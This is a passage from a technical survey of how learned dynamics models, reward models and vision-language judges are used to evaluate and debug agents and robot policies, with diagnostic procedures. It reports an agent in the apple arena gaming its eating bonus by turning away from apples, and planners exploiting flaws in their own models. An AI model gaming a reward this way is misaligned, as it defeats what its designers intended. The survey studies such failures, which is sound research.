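Suppose a sketch peaks at 0.75 as the agent reaches an apple. A reward model that peaks at 0.69 has a squared error of 0.0036 there, and one that peaks at 0.90 has an error of 0.0225. The first model has the lower loss, but its agent never receives the bonus.

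To deal with both problems, the researchers tried to make a better test set. In the learned simulator, they steered the agent straight towards apples from far away, which made the clips easy to sketch, and they drew the sketches carefully themselves. They gave up because they would have had to repeat this for all six arenas, though they thought it was probably the most principled solution.

They therefore had to choose the reward model's settings based on the agent's performance in the Unity arena. On a real task, each such trial would mean deploying an agent not yet shown to be safe, which ReQueST is meant to avoid.

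### Robot policies tested in learned video simulators

Video generators have improved greatly since then, and researchers now run whole test episodes inside them, mostly with robot arms. The policy chooses actions from a generated frame, and the video model generates the frames that follow. A person or a vision-language model then judges whether the robot succeeded.

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, compared a learned simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. They fine-tuned Google's Veo 2 video generator on robot recordings to predict the views from four cameras for a given sequence of robot poses. Eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot attempted five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people scored the generated videos. The simulator ranked the eight versions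 accurately. Its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones but were too low.

The study measures ranking errors by the mean maximum rank violation:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbb{1}[\,i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}\,]$$

Here R is a policy's real success rate, and the last factor is 1 if the simulator ranks the two policies in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For example, if three policies have real success rates of 80%, 60% and 50%, and the simulator predicts 50%, 30% and 40%, then it ranks the last two in the wrong order. Their real success rates differ by 10 percentage points, so the result is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.07.

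Neither this measure nor a correlation would change if a simulator halved every success rate. Good scores on both are enough for choosing the best of several policies, but they don't show whether that policy is reliable enough to deploy.

Choromanski and colleagues also edited the starting images to add unfamiliar objects, soft toys or a coloured cloth, then rebuilt the edited scenes in the real world. For their best policy, the simulator predicted fairly well which changes would do the most harm, with a correlation of 0.86 and a rank violation of 0.06. However, the correlation is very uncertain because it covers so few kinds of change.

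The simulator also helped find dangerous behaviour. When told to close a laptop, the simulated robot did so without first removing a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. The real robot did the same with props. An engineer can confirm a danger found this way, but a simulation that shows no danger may have missed one.

The generated videos still had visible faults, especially when the robot touched small objects. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Each rollout lasted 8 seconds, about half as long as an episode in the apple arena.

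### Familiar and unfamiliar policies

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that whether their video model overestimated or underestimated a policy's success depended on how similar the policy was to those in its training data. That data included rollouts of the robot policy OpenVLA in LIBERO, a programmed simulator that records true success. They tested OpenVLA itself and versions with random noise added to its actions, using GPT-4o to judge the generated videos.

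| Policy and tasks | True success in LIBERO | Success in the learned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA, Long | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Noise 0.1, all tasks | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Noise 0.2, all tasks | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Noise 0.5, all tasks | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The learned simulator underestimated the familiar policy and greatly overestimated the noisy ones. Quevedo and colleagues emphasise that it still ranked the four groups of tasks correctly, and the three noise levels too. It was much worse at comparing the familiar policy with the noisy ones. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, OpenVLA without noise succeeds 67% of the time in LIBERO and 42% in the learned simulator. The version with the least noise succeeds only 9% of the time in LIBERO but 50% in the learned simulator. The difference between 42%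 and 50% is within the margin of error, so the learned simulator's results gave no reason to prefer the policy without noise.

Quevedo and colleagues suggest that the video model generates false successes when given actions unlike those in its training data. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) similarly warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new situations or exploits a fault in the simulator. An agent that has planned using the simulator is especially likely to do either.

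More recent results are better on average. *WorldGym*, the later version of the study by Quevedo and colleagues, reports that success rates in the learned simulator correlate highly with those on real robots, though the project's website says that highly realistic object interaction remains difficult. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* tests eight policies in 4,188 generated rollouts and reports a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real trials.

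### Averages and single episodes

A simulator can predict averages well and still get many individual episodes wrong. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, uses the term "outcome preservation" for the stricter requirement that a generated rollout ends in the same success or failure as the real one.

*Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) tested two video models on 105 real RoboArena episodes from seven policies. Each model generated videos from the starting images and the recorded actions, and people labelled the videos. The paper's own model reproduced a third of the real successes, while the comparison model, Cosmos-Predict2.5, reproduced none.

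The average errors in the policies' success rates look much better partly because successes were rare. The published percentages imply that only nine of the 105 real episodes were successes, so a simulator that always predicted failure would have had an average error of just 8.6 percentage points. The new model's average error was 4.8 points, and Cosmos's was 7.6. The new model reproduced three of the nine successes.

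False successes are a greater danger when deciding whether to deploy an agent. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared people's labels of generated videos of two-armed robot tasks with the true outcomes in a programmed simulator. Existing video models often showed the robot completing the task after a grasp that had failed in the simulator. The new model, which had extra training to make its videos follow the robot's actions more faithfully, reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points over 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty.

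Both of these tests replayed fixed actions. When a policy chooses its own actions, a wrong frame can also change its next action, as *PiL-World* (2026) points out. *PiL-World* ran policies in a closed loop with its video model and compared the results with real trials on three tasks for two-armed robots.

### Checking the judge

When a vision-language model decides whether the robot succeeded, its mistakes also affect the measured success rate. Quevedo and colleagues checked GPT-4o on original videos with known outcomes. It recognised 95% of successes in LIBERO and 81% in recordings of a real robot, and it rarely labelled a failure as a success.

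*OSCAR* (2026) compared its judge, GPT-5, with human labels on 100 real robot clips, half of them successes. GPT-5 agreed with the human label on 78. It recognised 66% of the successes and 90% of the failures, and the paper concludes that it under-reports success. Whether it does depends on the policy. If p is the true success rate, these figures give an expected judged rate of

$$0.66\,p + 0.10\,(1-p) = 0.10 + 0.56\,p$$

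A policy that succeeds 80% of the time would appear to succeed 55% of the time, but one that succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed 16% of the time. The judge overrates any policy with a true success rate below about 23%. It also shrinks the differences between policies' measured success rates by almost half. It still ranks policies correctly if its error rates are the same for all of them, but those rates may differ because some policies fail in ways that look more like success.

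A judge that does well on real video may do worse on generated video. *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge 256 clips with known outcomes. GPT-5.4 was right on 81.6% of the true videos, but on only 64.5% and 66.4% of the versions generated by two video models. Its error rate was therefore about 18% on true video, and generated video added another 15 to 17 percentage points. The added errors could come from generated videos that show the wrong outcome or from images that are harder to judge. Having people label the same generated videos would help distinguish the two.

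Some researchers prompt the judge to look for typical faults in generated video. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) instructs Gemini 3.1 Pro to penalise objects that move without being properly touched, objects that keep sliding towards the goal after the gripper has withdrawn, and goals that appear after a sudden jump. The judge sees all 81 frames. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reruns part of the WorldGym test with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge and, following the original code, shows it only frames 0, 20 and 40. An object that jumped to its goal between two of those frames could look just like one that the robot had carried there.

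*World-Gymnast* (2026), which uses WorldGym to train policies, asks its judge about each rollout five times and takes the majority answer. This reduces random errors but not errors the judge makes consistently. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) chose two vision-language models as judges because they agreed moderately well with each other, though this doesn't show that either agrees with people. It also backed up its main result with measures that didn't depend on the judges.

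### Benchmarks of reward models for robots

*RoboReward* includes a benchmark for vision-language models that act as reward models. Given a recording of a robot and the instruction, the model rates the final result from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete success). The benchmark reports the model's error, which is the average distance between its ratings and the correct ones. If the correct ratings were spread evenly, always giving a 3 would produce an error of 1.2.

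Most public robot recordings show only successes, so the researchers had to create failures. They used language models to pair a video with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. When they trained a reward model without these artificial failures, its error on the whole benchmark rose from 0.85 to 1.45. The error hardly changed on recordings from RoboArena, which contain real failures, so a test on RoboArena alone would not have revealed the difference.

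People checked the benchmark's 2,831 examples, with only one person per example. The checker saw the proposed rating and GPT-5 mini's explanation of it, which could have influenced their judgment, and the researchers discarded any example the checker rejected. GPT-5 mini and a person therefore agreed on every artificial failure in the benchmark. This filtering probably removed some of the hardest cases, and it may have favoured GPT-5 mini when it was tested on the benchmark.

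GPT-5 mini had the second-lowest error of the 22 models, at 0.69, behind the researchers' own 8-billion-parameter model at 0.67. Qwen3-VL 8B, a small open model, had a much higher error of 0.89. On the RoboArena recordings, which human evaluators rated, GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than Qwen3-VL 8B, with an error of 0.86 compared with 0.85.

The overall ranking also poorly predicts how well a model will do on a particular robot. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.28 on one set of recordings to 1.37 on another. The top-ranked model had an error of 1.39 on a two-armed robot handling towels. The ranked models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

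Unlike Rahtz and colleagues, *RoboReward* found that a reward model's accuracy on held-out data predicted how well the trained policy performed. The researchers took reward models from different stages of training, along with the base model, and used each to train policies on three simulated tasks. The correlation between reward model accuracy and policy performance was 0.83.

Several differences could explain the contrast. The reward models ranged from untrained to fully trained, and a wide range makes a correlation easier to find. A program supplied exact labels, so there were no inconsistent sketches. The agents had already learned from demonstrations, which probably kept their behaviour closer to the test data. No bonus depended on the predicted reward crossing a threshold.

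The researchers also trained a real robot arm on two tasks, using rewards from a person, their own model or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| *RoboReward* model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

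Each percentage comes from only 20 trials, so the gap between 50% and 75% is five trials. The weak results with the Google model are easier to interpret because the researchers looked at individual ratings. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that had missed the handle and left the drawer shut, and 2 out of 5 to one that had opened it. It also gave full marks when the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel.

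## Tracing a failed episode to the policy, the dynamics model or the reward model

An agent can pass every check before deployment and still behave badly afterwards. Rahtz and colleagues developed two ways to investigate such failures in the apple arena, both of which examine the predictions on which the agent based its choice.

### Steering the simulator from the point of failure

One method repeats the keyboard check the researchers used before deployment, but starts the learned simulator at the moment the agent went wrong. Suppose the agent drove towards an apple but stopped too far away to eat it. The investigator feeds the real episode's frames up to that moment into the dynamics model's encoder. The encoder needs the whole history because the last frame may not show everything the agent has passed. The investigator then steers the simulated agent from the keyboard and watches the simulated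 picture and the graph of predicted reward.

One test is to keep driving towards the apple. If the apple grows in the picture but the graph stays flat, the reward model predicts no extra reward for getting closer. If the apple dissolves on the way, the dynamics model is at fault, and the graph can't be used to judge the reward model because there is no longer an apple to score. If the picture stays sharp and the graph climbs, both models support driving towards the apple. The planner must then have missed that move or found another plan with an even higher predicted reward.

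A person doesn't drive as the planner does, though, and a hand-steered route may never produce the pictures that led the planner astray.

### Inspecting the rejected plans

The other method is to examine those pictures directly. The planner picks one of its 128 action sequences in each round, and the investigator looks through the other 127, with their predicted pictures and rewards, for a plan that would have worked.

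The researchers explained the episode in which the agent turned its back on a visible apple by examining the sequences the planner had rejected. Some of these headed for the apple, but the predicted reward had not responded to it. More samples would not have helped, because the planner would have rejected the additional good plans for the same reason.

The method needs a record of the rejected plans. One episode in the arena has up to 18 rounds of planning, each with 128 sequences of 100 pictures, for a total of up to 230,400 pictures, or nearly 5 gigabytes before compression. Saving the action sequences and regenerating the pictures later takes less storage, but the investigator must also keep the version of the dynamics model that the agent used.

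When the policy is a trained network, there are no rejected plans to inspect, so the investigator has to supply an alternative, such as a demonstration.

### What went wrong in the apple arena

Some failures came from the dynamics model. In its predictions, apples appeared and disappeared as the agent moved, and in long predictions the scene sometimes became a jumble of colours. A model trained on 100,000 trajectories still had these faults to some extent, so Rahtz and colleagues suspect the cause is the network's design more than the amount of data.

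Other failures appeared in the predicted rewards. The ignored apple is the most striking case, but it was rare. More often, the reward fluctuated as an apple shimmered, or failed to rise steadily as the agent approached. Sometimes the reward had roughly the right shape but was too low to reach the 0.7 needed for the eating bonus. The researchers don't give counts for any of these failures.

The researchers suspect that poor pictures caused most of the reward errors. If an apple half vanishes from the picture, a drop in the predicted reward may be correct. Blur in the pictures had also affected the sketches used to train the reward model. But inconsistent sketching could produce a reward curve of the wrong height even without blur. The researchers couldn't separate the two explanations, so they made no firm recommendations about sketching.

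The agent also hacked the bonus, which was meant to reward eating but depended only on a sudden drop from a high predicted reward. It sometimes drove up to an apple and turned sharply away, so the apple left its view, the predicted reward dropped, and the agent received the bonus. Because the apple was still there, the agent could look back and repeat the trick, which it couldn't do after eating the apple.

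This can happen even when both learned models work perfectly. The sudden drop follows the sketching guidelines for when no apple is in view, and the planner found a high total, as it was meant to. The fault was in the guidelines, which made no distinction between an eaten apple and one outside the picture. An investigator who checks only the learned models and the planner will miss this fault.

Rahtz and colleagues trace the problem to an early decision to have the reward model score one picture at a time, because a single picture can't show that an apple has just disappeared. They also conclude that rewards with a value at every moment are hard to use for tasks with several stages. Separate curves for each stage need something to handle the jump between stages, as the bonus did, and a person drawing one curve for the whole task has to remember everything that has happened in the episode.

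### Plans that the planner never tried

The bonus also affected the planner. Because the rule switches on abruptly, the planner couldn't use gradients to improve a plan in small steps, so the researchers used random sampling instead.

Each sample was a run of 0 to 100 left or right turns, followed by driving straight ahead. This gives 202 combinations, assumed here to be equally likely. If five of them point the agent at the apple, the chance that 128 samples include none of the five is about 4%. For a small, distant apple that only one combination reaches, the chance of missing it is 53%. No sample can drive forward, turn and drive forward again, so any route with a bend takes at least two rounds of planning, and the first stretch must have a high predicted reward before the agent has turned the corner.

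Rahtz and colleagues don't list the planner among the causes of failure they observed. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) systematically tested planners for this fault. Its planners use the cross-entropy method, which draws 300 action sequences, keeps the best ten, draws the next 300 around those, and repeats. A plan scores better the closer its predicted outcome is to a picture of the goal, measured on compressed images. This scoring doesn't use human judgements, and neither do most of the recent studies that separate these faults. The tests in these studies would work with a learned reward model, but their failure rates may not carry over.

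For each failed task, Jia and colleagues already had an action sequence ā that solved it. They gave ā to the planner's own scoring system and compared its cost c with the costs of the candidates 𝒞 that the planner had evaluated. They call the failure a search failure if

$$c(\bar a) < \min_{a \in \mathcal C} c(a)$$

because the planner would have chosen the solution if it had sampled it. Otherwise they call it a scoring failure, since at least one bad plan scored as well as or better than the solution.

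| Task | World model | Failures | Search failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT: push a T-shaped block into position | DINO-WM | 34 | 29 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 |
| Wall: go through a door to a goal | DINO-WM | 25 | 19 |
| Metaworld: handle objects with a robot arm | DINO-WM | 67 | 0 |

With DINO-WM, giving the planner four times as many samples raised the number of PushT tasks solved from 62 to 70 of 96. The larger search didn't help the same model on Metaworld, where the planner solved 43 of 112 tasks instead of 45. Adding action sequences from demonstrations to the PushT planner's final candidates fixed 30 failures across the two models, all of them search failures. None of the ten scoring failures improved.

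Jia and colleagues also deliberately degraded the DINO-WM predictor by storing its numbers less precisely, while keeping the PushT tasks and the planner the same. At 6 bits, the share of scoring failures rose from 22% to 80%. The label therefore depends on the quality of the model, not just on the task.

Even when an episode is labeled a scoring failure, the planner may also have missed the solution. The label doesn't show whether the dynamics model predicted the wrong outcome or the reward model scored it incorrectly.

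### Scoring the same plan on predicted and real pictures

To separate those two faults, an investigator can carry out a plan in the original environment and give the real pictures to the reward model as well. Let o be a real picture, ô the predicted one for the same moment, r̂ the reward model and r the correct reward. The total error then splits into two parts:

$$\hat r(\hat o) - r(o) = \big[\hat r(\hat o) - \hat r(o)\big] + \big[\hat r(o) - r(o)\big]$$

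The first bracket is the change in the reward model's output caused by the faulty picture. The second is the reward model's error on the real picture. Suppose, for illustration, that the predicted picture gets 0.2, the real picture gets 0.7 and the correct reward is 0.9. The faulty picture accounts for −0.5 of the total error of −0.7, and the reward model for −0.2. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) uses the same split to show that a reward model accurate at every single step can still mislead a planner in long predictions, because its inputs drift.

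On Metaworld, Jia and colleagues found that nearly all of the problem was in the predictions. They measured how often the cost ranks a random success above a random failure. It did so 94% of the time when computed from real outcomes, but 54% of the time, barely above chance, when computed from predicted outcomes. The planner had picked the plans whose outcomes the model overrated most.

Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, ran 300 action sequences in a programmed simulator from each of 64 starting states per task. They then checked how closely ranking the sequences by the planner's score matched ranking them by true physical distance to the goal. With a model called LeWorldModel, the rank correlation for a simulated reaching arm was 0.46 when the score was applied to predicted outcomes and 0.98 when it was applied to real ones, so the dynamics model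 caused almost all of the ranking error. For PushT, the correlation rose from 0.19 to only 0.63, which suggests that the score was also at fault. In a task with a cube, it was close to zero for both predicted and real outcomes, so better predictions would not have helped.

The size of the prediction error would not have given the same answers. Min and colleagues divided the error into a part common to all 300 sequences and a part that differed between them. The common part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, however, correcting only the part that differed improved the ranking more, even though it left more total error. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) reports that models whose total errors were within 1% of each other could differ by 60 percentage points in success rate. One learned model in that paper had small errors everywhere but never predicted that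 the agent would pick up a key, and the agent never reached the goal. A low test loss therefore does not rule out the dynamics model as the cause of a failure.

A weakness of this comparison is that a network trained on real pictures may fail on predicted ones because they look unfamiliar, even when they contain all the necessary information. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* trained a classifier to detect obstacles from a driving model's internal states. The classifier's score, on an accuracy measure where 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.85 on observed states to 0.71 after 15 imagined steps. The paper attributes the drop to the dynamics model because the classifier was the same in both cases.

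Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, describes a case where that reasoning would have led to the wrong conclusion. He trained a network to estimate how many steps apart two pictures were. With one version of LeWorldModel, the network's error was 74% higher on imagined states than on real ones. After he trained it on both kinds of state, the difference was only 11%. Most of the information that had seemed missing was in the imagined states, in a form the network couldn't use before this training.

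Rahtz and colleagues trained their reward model for the apple arena only on predicted video, so real frames would be the unfamiliar ones. A bad score on a sharp, real frame of an apple might just mean that the network was not trained on such images. The investigator would also need someone to sketch rewards for the predicted video, to check whether the reward model scored that kind of image correctly.

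### Replacing one part at a time

These methods explain single episodes. To find out which part reduces the agent's performance most overall, an experimenter can replace a learned part with the true one and run the agent again. If performance improves, the learned part was limiting it.

Planning with the true dynamics requires a second copy of the programmed simulator. For each plan, the experimenter copies the current state of the episode into it, runs the actions and passes the resulting picture to the reward model. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) did this in three environments. In PushT, setting the positions of the objects did not restore the physics engine's internal state, so the second copy had to replay every action from the start of the episode.

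Replacing only the reward model is harder, because predicted pictures come without a true reward. The experimenter can't run the plan in Unity to get its reward, because that would replace the dynamics model too. Someone has to score the predicted pictures, or a separate network has to estimate the apples' positions from them, which adds a source of error. The replacement should also follow the sketching instructions, because a reward of 1 per apple eaten would change the planner's task as well as correct the reward model's mistakes.

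Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, replaced only the dynamics, in 600 episodes per task. Success rose from 66.2% to 76.8% in the cube task. In a task with two rooms, it fell from 87.7% to 85.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers then examined the plans they had recorded at two points in each failed episode. In 127 of 139 failures with the cube and 86 of 87 in the two rooms, none of the recorded plans reached the goal. They conclude that the search was the main limit.

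A misleading score could also have contributed, because the cross-entropy method draws each new batch around the plans that scored best. But when a batch contained successful plans, the score almost always ranked one of them first. The researchers kept the learned dynamics but started the search from a similar demonstration and added a second score learned from demonstrations, and success rose to 94.7% and 99.2%.

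*Moving Out* (2025), which studies agents that move objects with people, also found that true physics made only a modest difference. Its task-completion measure rose from 0.573 to 0.588 on a fixed map and from 0.554 to 0.621 on varied maps.

An agent can fail even when its dynamics model and reward model are both replaced. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, gave a planner the real simulator and the true distances of the gripper and objects from their targets. Looking five steps ahead, the planner succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away, but only 41% when it was twenty steps away. With the learned model, it succeeded 40% of the time at twenty steps. A robot often has to move its gripper away from the target to get into position, and a planner that looks only five steps ahead scores that detour as a loss.

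Singh changed only an agent's score, keeping the same learned dynamics model and planner. The agent had to reach goals 100 steps away in a two-room environment. With the first score, the distance between compressed pictures, it succeeded in 13 of 50 episodes. Lower was better, but the distance stopped rising once the agent was moderately far from the goal and then fell slightly. The agent could therefore improve its score by moving farther away, and in 26 of the 37 failures it finished farther from the goal than it had started. When Singh used the estimated number of steps to the goal instead, the agent succeeded in 49 of 50 episodes. The dynamics model's predictions were therefore good enough for this task, though the result comes from one environment and one training run.

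A replacement that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because a later part's output may not depend on its input, and repairing an earlier part then has no visible effect. For example, if a reward model gives every picture the same score, replacing bad learned pictures with perfect ones won't help the agent. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026), which tests the parts of an automated investment system, records replacements that change nothing as unresolved.

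### Why the order of repair matters

Suppose that an experimenter has managed all four combinations in the apple arena and measured the average number of apples eaten, out of three. These numbers are invented:

| | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learned dynamics | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| True dynamics | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Repairing both the dynamics model and the reward model gains 1.7 apples, but the share attributed to each depends on which is replaced first. If the experimenter starts with the dynamics model, that step gains 1.2 apples and replacing the reward model then adds 0.5. If the experimenter starts with the reward model, that step gains 0.3 and replacing the dynamics model then adds 1.4. The remaining gap of 0.1 apples, from 2.9 to a perfect 3, is due to the planner or to bad luck.

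The usual solution is to average over all orders, which gives the Shapley value, an idea from game theory. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) uses it to explain why two financial forecasts differ. In the apple example, the Shapley value assigns 1.3 apples to the dynamics model and 0.4 to the reward model. The two numbers add up to 1.7 and no longer depend on the order.

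But different systems can have the same averages. Suppose the agent eats 1.6 apples with only the dynamics replaced and 0.7 with only the reward replaced, while the other two results stay the same. Replacing the dynamics then adds 0.4 apples if done first and 2.2 if done second, while replacing the reward subtracts 0.5 if done first and adds 1.3 if done second. The averages are still 1.3 and 0.4, but an engineer who repaired only the reward model would make the agent worse. This can happen when the planner exploits a flawed dynamics model.

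*Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which covers failures of language-model agents, describes a failure that occurs only if two steps both go wrong. Repairing either step prevents it, so each looks fully responsible when tested alone, and the two effects add up to twice the damage. Once one step is repaired, repairing the other makes no further difference. The Shapley value gives each step half of the blame. It does the same when either fault alone is enough to cause the failure, although the engineer then has to repair both. Only the full table distinguishes the two cases.

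The table has four entries for two parts and eight when the planner is added as a third. Each entry requires enough episodes to measure a difference reliably.

### A procedure for a failed episode

For a single failure in a programmed simulator, these tests fit together in the following order.

1. Find the round of planning where the agent went wrong. Write an action sequence that would have succeeded from there, or take one from a demonstration, and run it to make sure that it works.
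2. Score this sequence exactly as the system scored its own plans, including any bonus. If it beats all of them, the planner never proposed it. Give the planner more samples or a less restrictive form of plan.
3. If it loses, run both this sequence and the agent's plan from the same state in the original environment, and score the real pictures. If the good sequence now wins, suspect the dynamics model, and watch its predicted video for missing or distorted objects.
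4. If the good sequence loses again, remove any hand-written rule and repeat the comparison. If the result changes, repair the rule.
5. If it doesn't change, show both real clips to a judge. A judge who prefers the good one disagrees with the reward model, which needs better training or more varied clips. A judge who prefers the bad one may have misleading instructions or a poor view, or may want something other than the hidden score.
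6. Repair the suspected part and test the agent on new episodes.

The good sequence has to fit within the length of a plan. In standard Metaworld, the goal was 100 steps away and the planner looked only six steps ahead, so Jia and colleagues had to build shorter tasks before they could apply their test. For the apple agent, the sequence must collect its reward within 100 steps. An investigator should also check what happens after the steps the agent carries out. *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* points out that planners often score the end of a plan but replan long before reaching it, which can make a usable dynamics model look bad.

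On a real robot, nobody can return the world to exactly the same state and try another plan. The investigator can still feed the recorded actions to the dynamics model and compare the predicted video with the real one. *Rollback* (2026) did this five times for each of eight failed attempts to pull out a block, and its reward model classified none of the 40 predicted videos as a success. This is reassuring about false successes in those episodes, but a reward model that never detected success would have given the same result. The test is also limited because the world model had trained on the same recordings. For a plan that the agent didn't carry out, the investigator has only the predicted video and a person's opinion of it.

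The diagnosis should also be compared with simply trying the repairs. Jia and colleagues had two remedies for their planners. One started the search from demonstrations, which should fix search failures. The other ignored the model and averaged the closest demonstrations, which should fix scoring failures. For 188 failures on new PushT episodes, exactly one of the two remedies worked, and the diagnostic label had matched it in 151. Shuffled labels would have been right in about 136. Choosing a remedy for each failure by its label fixed 277 of 446 failures, while a rule that chose one remedy for each version of the model fixed 287.

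## Failures produced by two components together

The procedure for a failed episode ends with one suspected part. It doesn't fit failures in which each part works acceptably on its own and the agent fails only when the parts work together.

### Correct rewards for pictures that never occur

*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) describes such a case in a simple video game called Shooter. A spaceship at the bottom of the screen moves left and right and fires at three targets near the top. Each shot costs 1 point. A hit earns 10 points, or 20 if the bullet strikes the middle of the target, and the explosion shows which kind of hit it was.

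The dynamics model predicts each pixel of the next frame from a patch of the current frame, 7 pixels by 5, centred on the same position. The patch is slightly too small, so for some pixels of a target it doesn't include the bullet underneath. The model therefore gets part of the explosion wrong and produces a frame that never occurs in the real game.

Someone who knew the rules would probably write a reward function that checks for the two kinds of explosion. This function would score every picture in the real game correctly. But it would give no reward for a malformed explosion, so in the planner's imagined rollouts a shot would lose a point and a hit would earn nothing.

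More data from the real game can't show what value to assign the malformed picture, because the picture never occurs there. Talvitie argues that 20 is the best value for planning, since the picture represents a hit in the middle. That value applies only to this dynamics model, because a model with a different flaw might produce the same picture after a miss.

### Training the reward model on predicted pictures

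Talvitie's remedy is to run the dynamics model and the real game from the same starting point with the same actions. At each step, the reward model receives the predicted picture and learns to output the real game's reward. It can then learn that a malformed explosion is worth 20.

The error that remains is called the hallucinated reward error. Talvitie proves that it limits how wrong the planner's predicted returns can be:

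$$\epsilon_{\text{val}} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\big|R(s_t,a_t) - \hat R(z_t,a_t)\big|\Big]$$

The left side is the average error in the predicted return of a rollout of T steps. On the right, s is the real situation at each step and z is the predicted one after the same actions. A more conventional bound adds the reward model's error on real situations to a penalty for every wrong prediction, as if each one could cause a reward error as large as the maximum reward. The new bound adds nothing for a wrong prediction that receives the right reward. It is therefore never looser than the conventional bound, and it has no separate term for errors in the dynamics.

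A second result shows that the true return lost by planning is at most 4/(1−γ) times ε_val, plus an allowance for the planner's own limits. At γ = 0.9, an average error of 0.1 could account for up to 4 points of this loss. The bound on ε_val assumes that chance plays no part in the environment and that the actions in a rollout don't depend on what happens during it, as when the planner picks them at random.

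In the experiments, the planner tested each possible action with 50 random rollouts of 20 steps. Over 50 trials, Talvitie compared a perfect, hand-written reward function with two reward models, one trained on real pictures and the other on predicted pictures. He also used a dynamics model trained on its own earlier predictions, which keeps long rollouts more stable. With the small patch, the agent still failed when it used the hand-written reward function, and did poorly with the reward model trained on real pictures. With the reward model trained on predicted pictures, it did about as well as a planner with perfect dynamics.

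The perfect reward function also did worse than both learned ones when the middle of each target moved from side to side, which the dynamics model could not predict from a single picture. The reward model trained on real pictures was not trained on flawed ones, so Talvitie regards its advantage over the perfect function as a coincidence of how it generalised.

The reward model in the apple arena also learned from predicted video, but if an apple faded in the video, the reward people sketched fell too. Talvitie's method would instead have paired the predicted frames with the reward for what happened in the real arena. An engineer could imitate this by having people sketch reward curves for real recordings and attaching the curves to the frames predicted for the same actions. But someone must first carry out those actions, so this can't supply labels for the dangerous behaviour that ReQueST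 shows only in predicted video.

A trained policy can absorb the same kind of error. Some agents learn a value for each situation, partly from simulated steps. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and Imani, 2020) proposes that this learning goes wrong when training moves the value of a real situation towards that of a simulated one, whose value may be meaningless. Its experiments support the idea, and it suggests simulating backwards from real situations so that training changes only the values of simulated ones. Without such a safeguard, repairing the dynamics model later would not correct the values the agent had already learned.

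### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

In Shooter, the planner undervalues a good plan. A planner is more likely to make the opposite error, overvaluing a bad plan, when it compares more plans. It picks the plan with the highest predicted return, and a plan can rank first because it is good or because the models overrate it.

In an invented example, one of 128 plans has a true return of 15, and both models are accurate on it. The other 127 each have a true return of 10, but the dynamics model's errors shift each plan's predicted return by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3, and the reward model's errors add an independent shift with a standard deviation of 4. The combined shift has a standard deviation of 5. The highest of 127 random draws is typically about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, so the highest predicted return among these plans is about 23, and the planner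 picks that plan and gets 10 instead of 15.

Of the 13 points by which the models overrate this plan, on average about 5 come from the dynamics model and 8 from the reward model. Perfecting either model alone would not help, because the best-looking bad plan would still have a predicted return of about 18 with a perfect reward model and about 20 with a perfect dynamics model, both above 15. An experimenter who replaced one model at a time would see almost no improvement either time and might blame the planner.

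Comparing more plans makes the overestimate larger. With the same errors, the best-looking of ten bad plans is overrated by about 8 points, and the best-looking of 10,000 by about 19. The overestimate would grow more slowly in a real system, because similar plans share many of their errors.

*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019) compares planning to an adversarial attack on the agent's own model. In its example, a planner controlling three valves in a simulated chemical reactor produced a plan that moved the valves abruptly, and the predicted reaction differed greatly from the real one. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021), an agent had to swing a ball into a cup, and a common failure was a plan that passed the ball through the bottom of the cup. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam,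 Abel and colleagues, 2018) calls this kind of failure planner overfitting and reports that three ways of restricting the plans reduced it.

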